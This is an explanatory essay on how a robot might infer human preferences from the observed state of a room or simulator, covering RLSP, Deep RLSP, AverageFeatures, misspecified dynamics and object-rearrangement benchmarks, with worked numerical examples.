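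Counting also misleads when some instances disappear before anyone counts them. A careful household might break each glass once in a hundred days, and a careless one once in ten. Both sweep up the pieces within two or three hours and buy a replacement. At any moment, about 99.9% of the glasses in the careful home are intact, compared with about 99.0% in the careless one. Finding twenty intact glasses is therefore only 1.2 times as likely in the careful home, even though the careless household breaks ten times as many.

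The sweeping is evidence that neither household wants broken glass on the floor. But an observer would learn more about how carefully they handle their glasses from the bin or the shopping receipts. The same caution applies to the claim that vases are usually intact, because people throw broken vases away and the observer may not count a heap of shards as a vase.

### Why most cliffs have no warning sign

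Shah himself gave a counterexample to inferring preferences by counting repetitions. A machine that has no model of the world's dynamics and simply preserves whatever is common would keep vases intact, but it might also prevent anyone from putting up a warning sign near a cliff, since most cliffs don't have one.

An observer should expect a cliff to have no sign almost regardless of what people want. In the baseline without people there would be no signs, and in the baseline with indifferent people there would be almost none, because carrying a post up a hill is work. The few cliffs with signs are more informative about people's preferences because someone made the effort to put the signs there.

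Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 3 of 1,000 cliffs have signs. One hypothesis is that people want warnings at some cliffs and have put signs at 0.3% of all cliffs. The other is that nobody cares and signs appear only by accident, at 0.01% of cliffs, perhaps because a film crew left one behind. The 997 bare cliffs together favour indifference by about 18 to 1. Each sign favours the first hypothesis by 30 to 1, so the three signs together favour it by 27,000 to 1. Overall, the evidence favours the hypothesis that people want warning signs at some cliffs by about 1,500 to 1. A machine that judged only by what most cliffs look like would conclude that people don't want signs.

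It would also matter where the signs are. If all three are among the ten cliffs with a footpath along the edge, signs are fairly common where people walk and absent where they don't. "Most cliffs are bare" is true only because the observer has counted remote and popular cliffs together. Similarly, many people keep glasses upside down in the cupboard, so whether glasses are usually upright depends on whether the observer counts those.

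*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) treats many kinds of evidence about preferences, including the state of the world, as choices from a set of options. A person who leaves the world in a certain state has implicitly chosen one of the pasts that could have led to it over those that would have led elsewhere. A bare cliff is very weak evidence of what people prefer, since nearly everything they might have done that year would have left it bare.

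The approach depends on knowing which options people had. Perhaps only the landowner may put up a sign, and the hikers who would like one have no say. According to Skalse and Abate (2024) in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, a 2020 study by Rachel Freedman and colleagues found that wrong assumptions about people's options can sometimes be catastrophic for the inference.

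People may also leave a cliff without a sign because they are mistaken about it. If the sea has hollowed out the rock underneath and nobody knows, the missing sign doesn't show that people are happy to stand there. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015) addresses such cases by inferring a person's preferences, false beliefs and biases together from their actions in a small gridworld. A few actions often fit several combinations, in which case the method keeps them all, weighted by plausibility. Its inferences captured the range of explanations that human judges gave for the same behaviour. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) studies a related obstacle: behaviour can leave open what model of the world an agent is acting on. An observer who sees only the cliff, and not anybody making a decision about it, has even less evidence.

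### A robot that preserves what it finds

Lindner and Shah tested a rule close to the machine that keeps cliffs bare. They called it AverageFeatures and used it as a comparison for their later version of RLSP. The rule ignores the past and uses the features of the observed state, suitably scaled, as the weights in the reward function. If it receives several states, it averages their features, so a feature that is common in the observations gets a high weight.

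They ran this rule on the gridworlds from the RLSP paper, with one observed state in each. In the battery world, Alice has used one of her two batteries to keep the toy train running. AverageFeatures gives a positive weight to the remaining battery, so the robot does not use it and the train stops. The later version of RLSP delivers the battery, as the original did. The spare battery, rather like a bare cliff, is there only because nobody has needed to do anything about it yet.

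In the apple world, the robot using AverageFeatures puts apples in the basket. But AverageFeatures also rewards it for staying where it started, so it avoids the furthest tree.

It also breaks the vase, because the programmers had described the room by its number of broken vases. That number was zero, so the rule gave the feature a weight of zero. Lindner and Shah think the rule would probably have spared the vase if the feature had been the number of unbroken vases. The two descriptions contain the same information, but the rule treats them differently because it preserves whatever there is a lot of.

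Each gridworld supplied only one state, so these runs test preservation without dynamics but not counting across many places. They do show that the cliff example raises a practical problem, since a rule of this kind hoards batteries when somebody builds it.

RLSP has a milder form of the same tendency, since the reward it infers usually favours the room as it is. Shah calls this a "status quo bias" in his dissertation. He proposes that the robot treat the inferred reward as an initial belief about what a person wants and revise it as the two interact. If a walking club turned up at a bare cliff with a sign and a spade, such a robot could take this as evidence of what people want, whereas the machine that preserves repetitions would try to stop them.

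### Ice crystals and anthills

Shah's other intuition was that a human is probably responsible for anything surprisingly orderly. A commenter on his post asked about spherical planets, ice crystals and anthills, which are orderly and common but not made by humans.

A good no-human baseline accounts for the first two. Gravity pulls large bodies into a round shape, and water molecules freeze into a regular lattice, so a machine that knows this would expect the same order on a planet without people and would not need human preferences to explain it.

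Anthills are harder to interpret because they need upkeep. If somebody kicks one over, the ants soon rebuild it. In the glass model, anthills have a high r, which an observer would look for as a sign of care. Someone who knew how quickly loose soil collapses, but had never heard of ants, would reasonably conclude that the gardener was rebuilding the heap. The baseline therefore has to include everything other than people that can make or repair a pattern. An observer who leaves something out is likely to read too much into the pattern. Humans are prone to this mistake too, because they readily see an agent behind order.

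A reply to the comment suggested that simulating the past might hint at when the differences between snowflakes matter, since shovelling snow might be different from photographing snowflakes. After a snowfall, the evidence of human preferences is mostly where the snow is missing. A bare strip of pavement is no more orderly than the snow on either side of it, but snow wouldn't be missing in a straight line up to every front door unless people had cleared it.

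An observer can also miss order that is there. Another comment gave the example of a cluttered desk whose owner knows exactly where everything is. A visitor who sees a mess and tidies it leaves the owner unable to find anything. So a machine that looks for order will miss some that people wanted, as well as finding some that nobody wanted. It does better to estimate how far things are from where they would have ended up by themselves, though for the desk this requires knowing what sort of pile forms when nobody has a system.

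### Dusty vases

A robot that doesn't realise dust settles by itself will infer that Alice wants her vase dusty. The glass model shows how confident the robot would become.

The first case uses the correct dynamics, with vases gathering dust instead of falling over. A clean vase becomes dusty at a rate of 0.1 a day. If Alice is indifferent to dust, she wipes each vase about once in a hundred days, and 91% of her vases are dusty at any time. If she wants dust, she never wipes them, and all of them are dusty. A dusty vase is only 1.1 times as likely if she wants dust as if she is indifferent. Since very few people want dust, the robot should go on assuming that she doesn't.

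A robot that believes dust appears only when someone puts it there gets very different numbers. It might expect 1% of vases to be dusty in an indifferent household, after an accident such as spilled flour, and 95% in a household that likes dust. A single dusty vase then favours the hypothesis that the household likes dust by 95 to 1, and two favour it by about 9,000 to 1. Seeing more dusty vases makes the robot surer that Alice is putting the dust there and doesn't help it notice its mistake.

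With the right dynamics, the dust is still evidence that Alice isn't very keen on cleanliness. If she cared enough to wipe her vases every day, only 9% would be dusty, so a dusty vase is ten times more probable if she is indifferent than if she is that keen. But in Lindner and Shah's example, Bob's room is messy because he is too busy to clean it, so the mess doesn't show how clean he would ideally like it to be.

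A robot can also overestimate decay. If it thinks heavy tumblers fall over as easily as ordinary glasses, it will treat twenty upright tumblers as evidence with a strength of 395,000 to 1, when the correct figure is 1.5 to 1.

### Can a machine learn the baselines?

Shah replied to such worries that a capable machine could learn the dynamics. This is convincing for dust. A robot can leave a vase alone for a month and then see that dust has gathered on it. A language model is trained on a great deal of writing about housework, so it would be surprising if it treated dust as something that people put there.

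But a robot can't learn the dynamics from the single state it starts with. Shah and colleagues suggest that it would have to learn them while acting, and revise its inferences about preferences as its model of the world improves. The model is least accurate at the beginning, so the robot might break Alice's vase before it has learned that vases break.

Lindner and Shah tried to have their algorithm learn how a simulated body moves, from recordings of random movements, instead of giving it the simulator. The reward function it inferred and the behaviour it learned did not carry over to the actual environment, so they went back to the simulator. This was in 2021 with fairly small networks, so it is weak evidence about what current systems could do. It does show that a model of the world can be good enough to learn from but not good enough for inferring a reward function that works in the actual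 environment.

Theoretical work on IRL suggests that "good enough" may be a demanding standard. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) shows that if the assumed dynamics are wrong, the usual models of human behaviour can't guarantee a reward function with the same best course of action as the true one. These include the Boltzmann-rational model that RLSP uses.

A glass at the edge of a table illustrates the error. Suppose it falls half the time, and Alice loses 2 points if it falls. Leaving it there loses her 1 point on average, so she avoids the edge about as much as she would avoid losing 1 point. A robot that assumes the glass falls only 10% of the time infers from the same caution that she loses 10 points when it falls. Because it underestimates the risk by a factor of five, it overestimates how much she minds by the same factor.

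Skalse and Abate study how large such errors can get. They define a distance between two reward functions that is zero only if both rank every possible way of behaving in the same order. Their analysis covers any mistake about how preferences lead to behaviour, including mistakes about the dynamics, and they conclude that a very mild mistake can produce a very large error in the inferred reward.

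This result shows what can happen in the worst case, and a typical household may pose less of a problem. Skalse and Abate also mention a partial remedy, an algorithm by Luca Viano and colleagues (2021) that reduces the effect of wrong dynamics. However, Skalse and Abate's analysis assumes that the machine knows what the person would do in every situation, and an observer who has only a room or a count of glasses knows much less.

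Asking people directly doesn't entirely remove the problem either. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) considers a setting where people compare pairs of behaviours and the machine observes only part of what happens. The machine has to infer the rest from its model of the dynamics, for instance whether the glasses at the back of a cupboard are still standing. If that model is wrong, the machine attributes people's answers to the wrong features and learns a distorted reward, even from honest comparisons.

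Shah's reply fits the no-human baseline much better than the indifferent-human one. How fast dust settles is a matter of physics that a machine can check. How often people would right a fallen glass *if they didn't care about it* is also a factual question, but to observe the answer, the machine would have to find people who don't care, which requires already knowing something about their preferences. Those preferences are what it was trying to find out.

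Skalse and Abate cite a result by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann (2018) that a machine can't learn both what people want and how their wants lead to behaviour from a single set of data if it relies only on a preference for the simplest overall explanation. It also needs assumptions or information from outside the data.

*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which covers work on the same problem in economics and machine learning, describes one form this outside knowledge could take. The reward can be identified exactly under a condition from van der Laan and colleagues, which requires the analyst to know some way of behaving whose expected reward is zero in every state. For the glasses, this might mean knowing that people gain and lose nothing by leaving every glass as it is, whether upright or fallen. The value of righting a glass could then be measured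 from that baseline. But the analyst would have to know this beforehand, and it isn't true of people who hate fallen glasses.

An approximate model of indifferent people might be enough, depending on how the machine uses the reward it infers. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) examines how errors in the assumed human model affect the inferred reward. According to the paper, the reward is meant for use where the observed behaviour can't be copied, and in some environments small errors in the reward lead to large differences in the outcome. A robot that has slightly misjudged how much people mind fallen glasses may do well in the kitchen where it learned this and badly on the ferry.

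A machine could estimate the indifferent-human baseline from things that people handle in much the same way but evidently don't look after, such as empty paper cups after a concert. If half the cups on the tables are on their sides by the end of the evening, that gives a rough idea of how often drinking vessels end up that way when people have stopped caring about them. The estimate would need correcting for the weight of the cups and the size of the crowd, which are matters of fact. It also assumes that the concertgoers don't care about the cups, which seems safe enough to a human observer, who already knows a lot about what people want.

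## The balancing cheetah: inference from one state in a physics simulator

RLSP works in a gridworld because it can list every state of the board. Physical objects have far too many states for that. One of the simplest objects researchers use to test control programs is a pole hinged to a cart, which moves left and right to keep the pole upright. Its state consists of four numbers: the cart's position and speed, and the pole's angle and speed of rotation. A program that rounded each number to one of 100 values would still have to consider 100 million states. A body with ten such numbers would have 10²⁰ states.

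A program could instead simulate many random pasts and keep the ones that end in the observed state. But when positions and speeds vary continuously, the chance that a random past ends in exactly that state is zero.

Lindner and Shah avoid both problems by starting at the observed state and simulating backwards, so that every simulated past ends at that state. They call this version Deep RLSP, because it uses neural networks for several parts that people had previously written by hand. They tested it in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. In one task, a two-legged "cheetah" had to learn to balance on its front leg, and the algorithm was given only a single state in which the cheetah was already balancing.

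Such a state takes less human effort to collect than other evidence about what people want. Lindner and Shah point out that an earlier method needed a person to compare video clips of the cheetah 750 times to teach it to run forwards.

### Working backwards from the observed state

In a forward simulation, a *policy* selects an action in the current state, and the dynamics determine the next state. Deep RLSP learns the reverse of each. Its *inverse policy* predicts which action somebody just took to reach a state, and its *inverse dynamics* predict the state before that action. Alternating between the two produces a possible past, one step at a time.

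The algorithm uses these pasts to improve its guess about the reward function. It simulates backwards from the observed state and adds up the features along the way. Then it simulates forwards from the point where each past began, using the policy that suits its current guess, and adds up the features again. As in the original algorithm, the weights change in proportion to a difference, here the one between these two totals:

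change in θ ∝ E[Σ f(s)] backwards − E[Σ f(s)] forwards

E stands for the average over many simulations. The experiments used 200 in each direction. If the observed vase is intact but the current guess is that Alice enjoys breaking vases, only the forward simulations contain broken ones, so the weight on broken vases falls. The weight stops changing once the two totals are equal.

Lindner and Shah dropped the original algorithm's correction for luck, because it averages out to zero and takes a lot of computing.

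The inverse policy has to change with the guess about the reward, because how somebody probably reached a state depends on what they wanted. It can also depend on where they started. In Lindner and Shah's example, an observer who sees Alice leaving San Francisco airport should infer a different flight if she set out from Tokyo than if she set out from New York. Deep RLSP ignores this information and trains its inverse models on a mixture of movements that don't have to begin at a known starting point.

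The number of steps Deep RLSP looks back matters much less than it did for RLSP. It begins with pasts one step long and gradually extends them to ten. The risk is that it could explain any state by assuming that things had always been that way and nobody had done anything. Lindner and Shah did not run into this problem, and a variant that made some use of the starting state gave similar results in most tasks.

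Deep RLSP still represents the reward as a weighted sum of features, but it learns the features too. The body first moves at random, and the resulting states are used to train an autoencoder, which is a pair of neural networks. One network encodes each state as a list of 30 numbers, and the other is trained to rebuild the state from that list. These 30 numbers become the features. Lindner and Shah kept this step separate because a single observed state contains too little information to choose both the features and the weights. A network that had to do both would probably learn to reward only the observed state.

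An autoencoder keeps whatever helps it rebuild a state, which may not be what people care about. This is a minor problem for the simulated cheetah, whose state contains little besides posture and speed. It was a bigger problem in the gridworlds, where nothing distinguishes a door from any other location, so Lindner and Shah went back to the handwritten features there. A network trained to rebuild photographs of Alice's living room might learn many features of the wallpaper and none for a crack in the vase.

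### Running backwards and keeping a pole upright

The main experiments used the pole on its cart, the cheetah and a one-legged hopper. For each task, Lindner and Shah trained an expert with the true reward and took one, ten or fifty states from its performance. Deep RLSP inferred a reward function from those states alone. The researchers then trained a new policy on the inferred reward and scored that policy with the true reward.

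They compared the result with AverageFeatures, the rule that rewards states whose features resemble the observed ones, without trying to reconstruct the past. They also tried *generative adversarial imitation learning* (GAIL), which trains a policy until a second network can't distinguish its behaviour from the expert's. GAIL had more information because, with each state, it also received the expert's action and the next state.

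These are the average scores over three runs when each method started from a single state. The standard errors in brackets measure how uncertain each average is.

| Task | Expert | Deep RLSP | AverageFeatures | GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing the pole | 1,000 | 303 (299) | 6 (2) | 1,000 (0) |
| Cheetah running forwards | 13,236 | 4,591 (2,073) | 6,466 (3,343) | −288 (55) |
| Cheetah running backwards | 13,361 | 5,730 (2,733) | 12,443 (645) | −335 (46) |
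| Hopper, episode ends at a fall | 3,274 | 68 (8) | 99 (45) | 991 (9) |
| Hopper, a fall costs points | 3,363 | 1,850 (634) | 2,537 (363) | 990 (9) |

AverageFeatures scores more than twice as high as Deep RLSP at running backwards, and nearly as high as the expert. It still leads when both methods are given ten or fifty states. At running forwards, the two methods' scores are too close to separate with three runs. Lindner and Shah conclude that a single state specifies running very well, even for a method that uses no information about the dynamics beyond what the features contain.

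The pole gives the opposite result, with AverageFeatures scoring 6 out of 1,000. The cheetah's running also takes constant effort, so the need for upkeep can't be the whole explanation. Another likely reason is that balancing the pole allows less error. AverageFeatures uses the observed features as weights, so a state in which those features are twice as large earns twice the reward. That does no harm if the feature is speed, because the true reward also favours running faster. But if the pole leaned slightly to the right in the observed state, the reward could favour leaning further, and the pole would fall. The actual features are 30 learned numbers with no such simple meaning, so this is only a rough account.

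Deep RLSP can correct such a mistake. If the current reward makes the pole fall in the forward simulations but not in the backward ones, the algorithm uses the difference to adjust the weights. Preserving the observed state is therefore sometimes enough, but reconstructing how it came about is more useful when a small error would destroy that state.

The evidence for the second half of that claim is weaker than the scores suggest. An average of 303 with a standard error of 299 fits three runs in which one kept the pole up for about 900 steps and two dropped it almost immediately. The averages for ten and fifty states, 335 and 339, fit the same pattern. The variant that used information about the starting state scored 6 from one state, 667 from ten and 5 from fifty, which fits two successes in nine runs. Altogether, Deep RLSP seems to have balanced the pole in about five of 18 runs. AverageFeatures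 failed in all nine of its runs.

Under random movements, the pole falls so quickly that the inverse dynamics model never learns what a balanced pole looks like, so Lindner and Shah also gave Deep RLSP recordings of an expert balancing it. AverageFeatures used features learned from the same recordings and still failed, so the recordings don't explain why Deep RLSP did better. However, the successful runs did draw on more than a single state.

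The hopper's scores depend heavily on how the researchers counted falls. Deep RLSP's policies hopped but tended to fall forwards, which ended the episode and left them with a score of 68. GAIL's policies stood still or fell over slowly, and scored 991. When Lindner and Shah let the episode continue after a fall and subtracted points instead, Deep RLSP's score rose to 1,850 and GAIL's stayed the same.

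Giving Deep RLSP more states helped less than one might expect. Its average score for running backwards rose from 5,730 with one state to 7,917 with ten, then fell slightly to 7,588 with fifty. Reliability improved more, with the standard error dropping from 2,733 with one state to 249 with ten. All the states came from the same expert doing the same thing, so the additional ones mostly repeated the information in the first.

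### Balancing and jumping

Running has an obvious reward function, so nobody needs to infer one from a single state. For a harder test, Lindner and Shah chose behaviours that would be difficult to specify. They used an algorithm called DADS, which finds distinct ways for a body to move without aiming at any particular task, and discarded every result that was a form of running. The cheetah's two remaining skills were moving forwards in big leaps and creeping forwards while balancing on one leg.

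Lindner and Shah had no true reward to score the results against, so they judged them by watching videos. They also tried a numerical measure, training a network to tell the copies from the originals, since a good copy should be harder to detect. The differences were small, and policies that looked nothing like the original did about as well as good ones, so they decided the measure was not useful.

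Deep RLSP learned to balance fairly well from a single state. The cheetah stayed on one leg and moved forwards in small hops, though it sometimes dropped back to its feet or fell on its back. AverageFeatures produced nothing resembling either skill. GAIL, given one state with the action and the next state, got the cheetah to balance on its front leg and head, but the cheetah didn't move forwards very much. With more data, GAIL's policies no longer looked like balancing.

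Jumping was much harder for Deep RLSP to learn. With one state the cheetah hopped erratically, with ten it made slightly bigger jumps, and with fifty it matched the original fairly closely.

Lindner and Shah suggest that a single state is more informative when the cheetah is balancing than when it is jumping. A balancing cheetah is on its front leg and its joints are hardly moving, so it can't be in the middle of a flip, and few other behaviours would put it in that position. A cheetah in mid-air with fast-moving joints could be doing many kinds of jump, so an observer needs several moments to see how it takes off and lands.

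The balancing cheetah is like an upright glass on a ferry, since something must be keeping it upright. Several states of a jumping cheetah give information that one state can't, because each shows a different part of the movement.

However, the good results came from the policies that Deep RLSP learned while inferring the reward. When Lindner and Shah trained new policies for longer on the final reward functions, those policies did much worse. The jumps became very erratic, and the balancing cheetah tended to fall over or do forward flips. The inferred reward evidently left out something important about balancing, which showed only when a policy was optimized harder for that reward. More training within Deep RLSP seemed to reduce the discrepancy, but it required more computing power than the researchers had available.

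### From the simulator to a room

The states in these experiments include the speed of every joint as well as its position, which makes inference easier than it would be from a still picture. A photograph of the cheetah in mid-stride might not show whether it was running forwards or backwards, which were two of the five tasks.

Deep RLSP also looks back only 10 steps, while the expert kept the pole balanced for 1,000. When Lindner and Shah extended the simulated past to 30 steps, the results got worse. They attribute this to errors in the inverse dynamics, which accumulate because each guess about an earlier state starts from the previous guess. If errors grew by 20% with each step, they would be about 6 times as large after 10 steps and 237 times as large after 30.

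This is a serious limitation for Alice's vase, because she may never have come near it in so few steps. Short pasts suit a balancing cheetah better, since it would quickly lose its balance if it stopped trying to keep it.

Lindner and Shah found it hard to train good inverse models even in the simulator. They doubted that their fairly simple methods would work for much bigger environments or real robots, but hoped that general progress in learning models of the world would help.

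The expert whose states Deep RLSP observed was a program rather than a person. It controlled a simulated body, and the learner controlled an identical one. Lindner and Shah acknowledge that this allowed them to use the inferred policy directly as the robot's policy. A household robot can't use Alice's policy this way, because its body is different from hers and it usually shouldn't do what she was doing. It has to infer what she wanted and work out how to act on that with its own arms or wheels, so it would have to rely on the inferred reward, which led to forward flips in the simulator.

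### Would recordings work better?

Shah guessed that a machine would learn more from months of recorded behaviour than from RLSP. A reasonable objection was that recording many people for another year is expensive, while assuming a longer past for RLSP takes only more computing. Recordings also bring diminishing returns, so RLSP might catch up at the same cost.

Shah still expected the recordings to do significantly better, but he saw one possible advantage in RLSP's bias towards the status quo. A machine that maximised the reward RLSP inferred might do less damage than one that maximised a richer but still imperfect account of what people want.

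The later experiments give RLSP little support on either point. Longer pasts take more computing time, and they also made Deep RLSP less accurate. The forward flips show that optimising an inferred reward harder can make a machine behave worse, although a cheetah learning a skill differs from a robot trying to leave a room undisturbed.

GAIL's poor scores are weak evidence that recordings are less useful than Shah thought, because GAIL received at most fifty moments of behaviour, each lasting one step, and Shah was talking about months of recordings from many people. Nobody has yet compared Deep RLSP with a method given recordings on that scale.

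### Later methods

No method published between 2022 and 2026 appears to train a robot from one observed state in a more realistic setting. The closest later work is *Inferring the Future by Imagining the Past* (Chandra, Chen and colleagues, 2023), which compares its algorithm with both versions of RLSP. That algorithm is meant to model how people guess somebody's goal from a snapshot, so it infers goals but doesn't train a robot to pursue them.

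Like Deep RLSP, the new algorithm traces possible pasts backwards from the observed state. Chandra and colleagues took the technique from computer graphics, where programs follow rays of light backwards from the camera because most rays that leave a lamp never reach the camera. Similarly, most journeys through a building don't pass through the spot where an observer saw somebody. In a 7-by-7 gridworld, an earlier method simulated more than 300,000 journeys for each possible goal, while the new algorithm gave comparable results with ten.

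It also drops RLSP's assumption that Alice's plans end when the robot arrives. On the podcast TalkRL, Shah called that assumption one of two reasonable choices, the other being to treat the observed state as a random moment in an endless history. Chandra and colleagues assume that the snapshot could come from any point between the start of a journey and its goal, and they consider journeys of every length. They weight each path through the observed state by its probability divided by its length. If a path of 5 steps and a path of 50 are equally probable, the shorter one counts ten times as much, because a random snapshot of it is ten times as likely to show that state.

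Chandra and colleagues also left out speeds in one test, which used a pole on a cart. The algorithm received only the positions of the cart and pole and had to infer how fast each was moving. When the pole had nearly fallen to the left, it inferred that the pole was falling fast and that the cart was moving quickly to the left to get back under it. When the pole was almost upright, it inferred that the pole was hardly rotating and that the cart might be moving either way.

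This removes one of Deep RLSP's advantages, but only by supplying a trained controller for balancing the pole. The algorithm therefore started with the goal and had to infer only the motion, whereas Deep RLSP was given the motion and had to infer the goal. An observer with a photograph of an unfamiliar scene would have to infer both.

The situation RLSP assumes also appears in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026), which imagines a person building a city in the video game Minecraft for a long time before an AI system arrives. The person has a particular arrangement of buildings, parks and paths in mind and keeps building after the system arrives. An algorithm that treated the city as finished when the system arrived could wrongly infer that the builder wanted nothing on an empty plot.

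## Laptops on desks: learning where people want things to go

A laptop may be on a desk because its owner wants to type at a comfortable height, be near a socket, or keep it from being stepped on. She may also just be in the habit of leaving it there. Shah's heuristic suggests that people probably care about the pattern, but it doesn't distinguish between these reasons. A robot needs to know the reason to decide where to put a laptop in a room without a desk.

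Suppose Alice rents a holiday cottage and asks a robot to unpack her laptop. The cottage has a kitchen table far from any socket, one free socket near the floor in the hall, and a high shelf.

| What the robot thinks the desk was for | Where it puts the laptop |
|---|---|
| Typing at a comfortable height | On the kitchen table |
| Keeping the battery charged | On the hall floor, next to the socket |
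| Keeping the laptop away from people's feet | On the high shelf |
| Nothing in particular, Alice is just used to it | Wherever Alice last left it |

Alice probably wants the first three things to some degree, and her desk at home provides them all. At the cottage, she might be happiest with the kitchen table and an extension lead, but the robot could work this out only if it had learned that both the height and the socket mattered. If it had learned only to value laptops on desks, it would have no reason to prefer one place there to another.

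Seeing more laptops on desks wouldn't help the robot choose among the four explanations, because they all predict this about equally well, so the likelihood ratio between any two stays near 1. The robot would learn more from places where desks differ in which advantages they have. Suppose an office has ten desks and only four have a socket. If the first four people to arrive take those four, they probably want the sockets, since this would happen by chance on only one morning in 210. But if the same four desks are also the ones by the window, the robot still can't tell whether people want the sockets or the window.

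People make many arrangements as means to something else, not as ends in themselves. RLSP doesn't separate the two, because its reward function just adds up points for features. This may be why it gave a small positive weight to carrying apples in the apple world, although Alice only carried them to get them into the basket. Mistaking a means for an end does little harm until circumstances change and the means no longer serves the same end.

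### The day before the move

In Shah's example of circumstances changing overnight, boxes fill Alice's living room the day before she moves house. By the heuristic, they are strong evidence of a preference, because there would be no boxes without people and very few if people didn't care about them, and Alice has spent days filling and taping them. She does care about the boxes, but only until she has unpacked them in her new home. A robot that mistook a living room full of boxes for her goal might try to stop the movers from carrying them out.

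If RLSP didn't assume that Alice's plans end when the robot arrives, the robot could consider that she might have a later use for the boxes. It would still need to know what people use boxes for.

An example with invented numbers shows how much depends on that knowledge. If people move every seven years and live among boxes for two weeks each time, then on a random day about 0.55% of homes will have boxes. Somebody who liked living among boxes would have them every day. The boxes are therefore about 180 times more probable if Alice likes them than if she is an ordinary person who moves occasionally. The robot should still conclude that she is moving, because hardly anyone likes boxes that much. If one person in 10,000 does, then out of 10,000 homes about 55 are in the middle of a move and one belongs to someone who likes living among boxes. A robot that didn't know people move house would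 have no explanation left except that Alice likes boxes.

A robot that visited many homes, or stayed in Alice's for a year, would correct its mistake about the boxes, because it would find that boxes are rare and soon disappear. More observation wouldn't correct a mistake about the laptop, which is on the desk every day because Alice needs it there.

### Earlier arrangements and half-filled shelves

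People who build household robots face the same problem when they want a robot to put things away as its owner would. Ramachandruni and Chernova (2025), in *Personalized Robotic Object Rearrangement from Scene Context*, distinguish two sources of evidence. *Prior context* is how the user has arranged things in the past. *Current context* is what is already on the shelves when the robot starts. In their example, a user has kept peanut butter in several different places, so the robot can't tell from the prior context alone where it goes. But the bread is now on the bottom-left shelf, and the user likes to keep sandwich ingredients together, so the peanut butter should go there too.

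Ramachandruni and Chernova created a benchmark called PARSEC to compare methods. They hired 75 online workers to each arrange six sets of objects in one environment, which was a pantry, fridge, bathroom cabinet, bedroom dresser or display shelf. Three workers failed attention checks, which left 432 arrangements by 72 people, covering 93 categories of object and 15 environments.

The researchers turned these into about 110,000 examples by removing objects from finished arrangements. Each method has to put the missing objects back, and can use the same user's other five arrangements as prior context and the objects still in place as current context. The scores below are the average share of objects that each method put on the surface the user had chosen.

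| Method | Prior context | Current context | New users, familiar environments | Unfamiliar kinds of environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ContextSortLM | yes | yes | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| APRICOT, without asking questions | yes | yes | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| TidyBot, with one random earlier arrangement | yes | no | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| ConSOR | no | yes | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| CF | yes | no | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| NeatNet | yes | no | 0.28 | not applicable |
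| CF+ | yes | yes | 0.23 | not applicable |

Ramachandruni and Chernova, who developed ContextSortLM, conclude that robots do better with both kinds of context. The two best methods use both, but so does the worst. The top three are the only ones that use a large language model, in each case a 2023 version of GPT-4, so much of their lead may come from general knowledge about pantries and fridges. TidyBot was also at a disadvantage because it was given only one of the five earlier arrangements. Running a single method with and without each kind of context would have been a cleaner test.

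The current arrangement is more useful when the shelves are fairly full. With eight or twelve objects already in place, ConSOR made about as many errors as TidyBot, even though ConSOR had no data on the user's past arrangements.

The researchers also counted errors based only on which objects were together, regardless of shelf. If a user keeps three mugs on the left shelf and three bowls on the right, and a robot swaps the two groups, all six objects are on the wrong shelf but the grouping is perfect. When the shelves were fairly empty, all the methods were better at grouping than at choosing the shelf.

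Ramachandruni and Chernova note that when the shelves are identical, people pay more attention to what goes together than to exactly where it goes. Someone might keep all their mugs together but use the left and right shelves interchangeably. A robot that had seen the mugs only once, on the left shelf, couldn't tell whether this person wanted them together or wanted them on the left. After several arrangements it could, because only the grouping would recur. Repetition by a single person can therefore help a robot describe a preference correctly, even if it doesn't reveal the reason for it.

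ContextSortLM turns each earlier arrangement into rules and merges them into a list that can give several acceptable places for the same object. APRICOT's version writes a description in ordinary prose, which according to the researchers tends to overgeneralise and group too many things together. But ContextSortLM's list also picks up accidents. If somebody once left a coffee mug in the fridge, ContextSortLM may treat the fridge as a place for mugs.

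### How consistent are people?

Some earlier datasets came from written rules, such as "put produce on the middle shelf", instead of real users. Ramachandruni and Chernova compared five of their users with two personas based on such rules, all arranging the same fridge. A real user's arrangements resembled one another less than a persona's did, and the similarity between users also varied more than the similarity between personas.

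This comparison covers only one fridge, and a persona that follows a fixed rule is bound to be consistent. But it shows a risk in testing robots on such personas. A method that assumes every object has a single correct place would do well with them and badly with people who don't mind where some things go.

The researchers also asked 108 online raters to judge the four strongest methods on 36 examples. Each rater saw the user's earlier arrangements, summarised them in writing, and then picked any predictions they thought perfectly matched the user's preferences. These are the percentages of raters who picked each method's prediction. They add up to more than 100 because a rater could pick several.

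| Method | Identical shelves, one above another | Identical shelves in a grid | Different kinds of surface |
|---|---|---|---|
| ContextSortLM | 40.5 | 37.8 | 60.7 |
| APRICOT, without questions | 45.2 | 43.2 | 7.1 |
| TidyBot | 21.4 | 27.0 | 25.0 |
| ConSOR | 26.2 | 24.3 | 28.6 |
| None of them | 16.7 | 27.0 | 3.6 |

ContextSortLM matched users' own choices better than APRICOT in all three kinds of environment, but the raters preferred APRICOT in two of them. Few of the differences in the raters' rankings were statistically significant, and Ramachandruni and Chernova take this to mean that people tolerate reasonable variations. The raters did object when a method put irrelevant things in places with a special purpose, such as a vegetable drawer.

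However, the raters had not made the arrangements themselves, so they had to infer a stranger's preferences from the same evidence the robot had. Some of those who rejected all four predictions wrote that the preferences were unclear. Their answers are better evidence of how people interpret an arrangement than of what its owner wants.

All these arrangements were also made online, where it takes no effort to put a heavy pan on the top shelf. They record only where people chose to put things. In a real kitchen, people live with an arrangement for months and gradually move things out of places that turn out to be awkward. On the other hand, the researchers know that the user placed every object in the online data, whereas a toaster may be on a real kitchen counter because the previous tenant left it there.

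### Asking people for their reasons

If an arrangement doesn't make the reasons behind it clear, a researcher can ask people to explain them. *Explaining Why Things Go Where They Go* (Fashae, Burke and colleagues, 2026) divides people's reasons into four kinds. *Spatial practicality* means putting things where they fit the room, and *habitual convenience* means keeping frequently used things within easy reach. *Semantic coherence* means keeping things used for the same task together, and *commonsense appropriateness* means putting things where most people would look for them.

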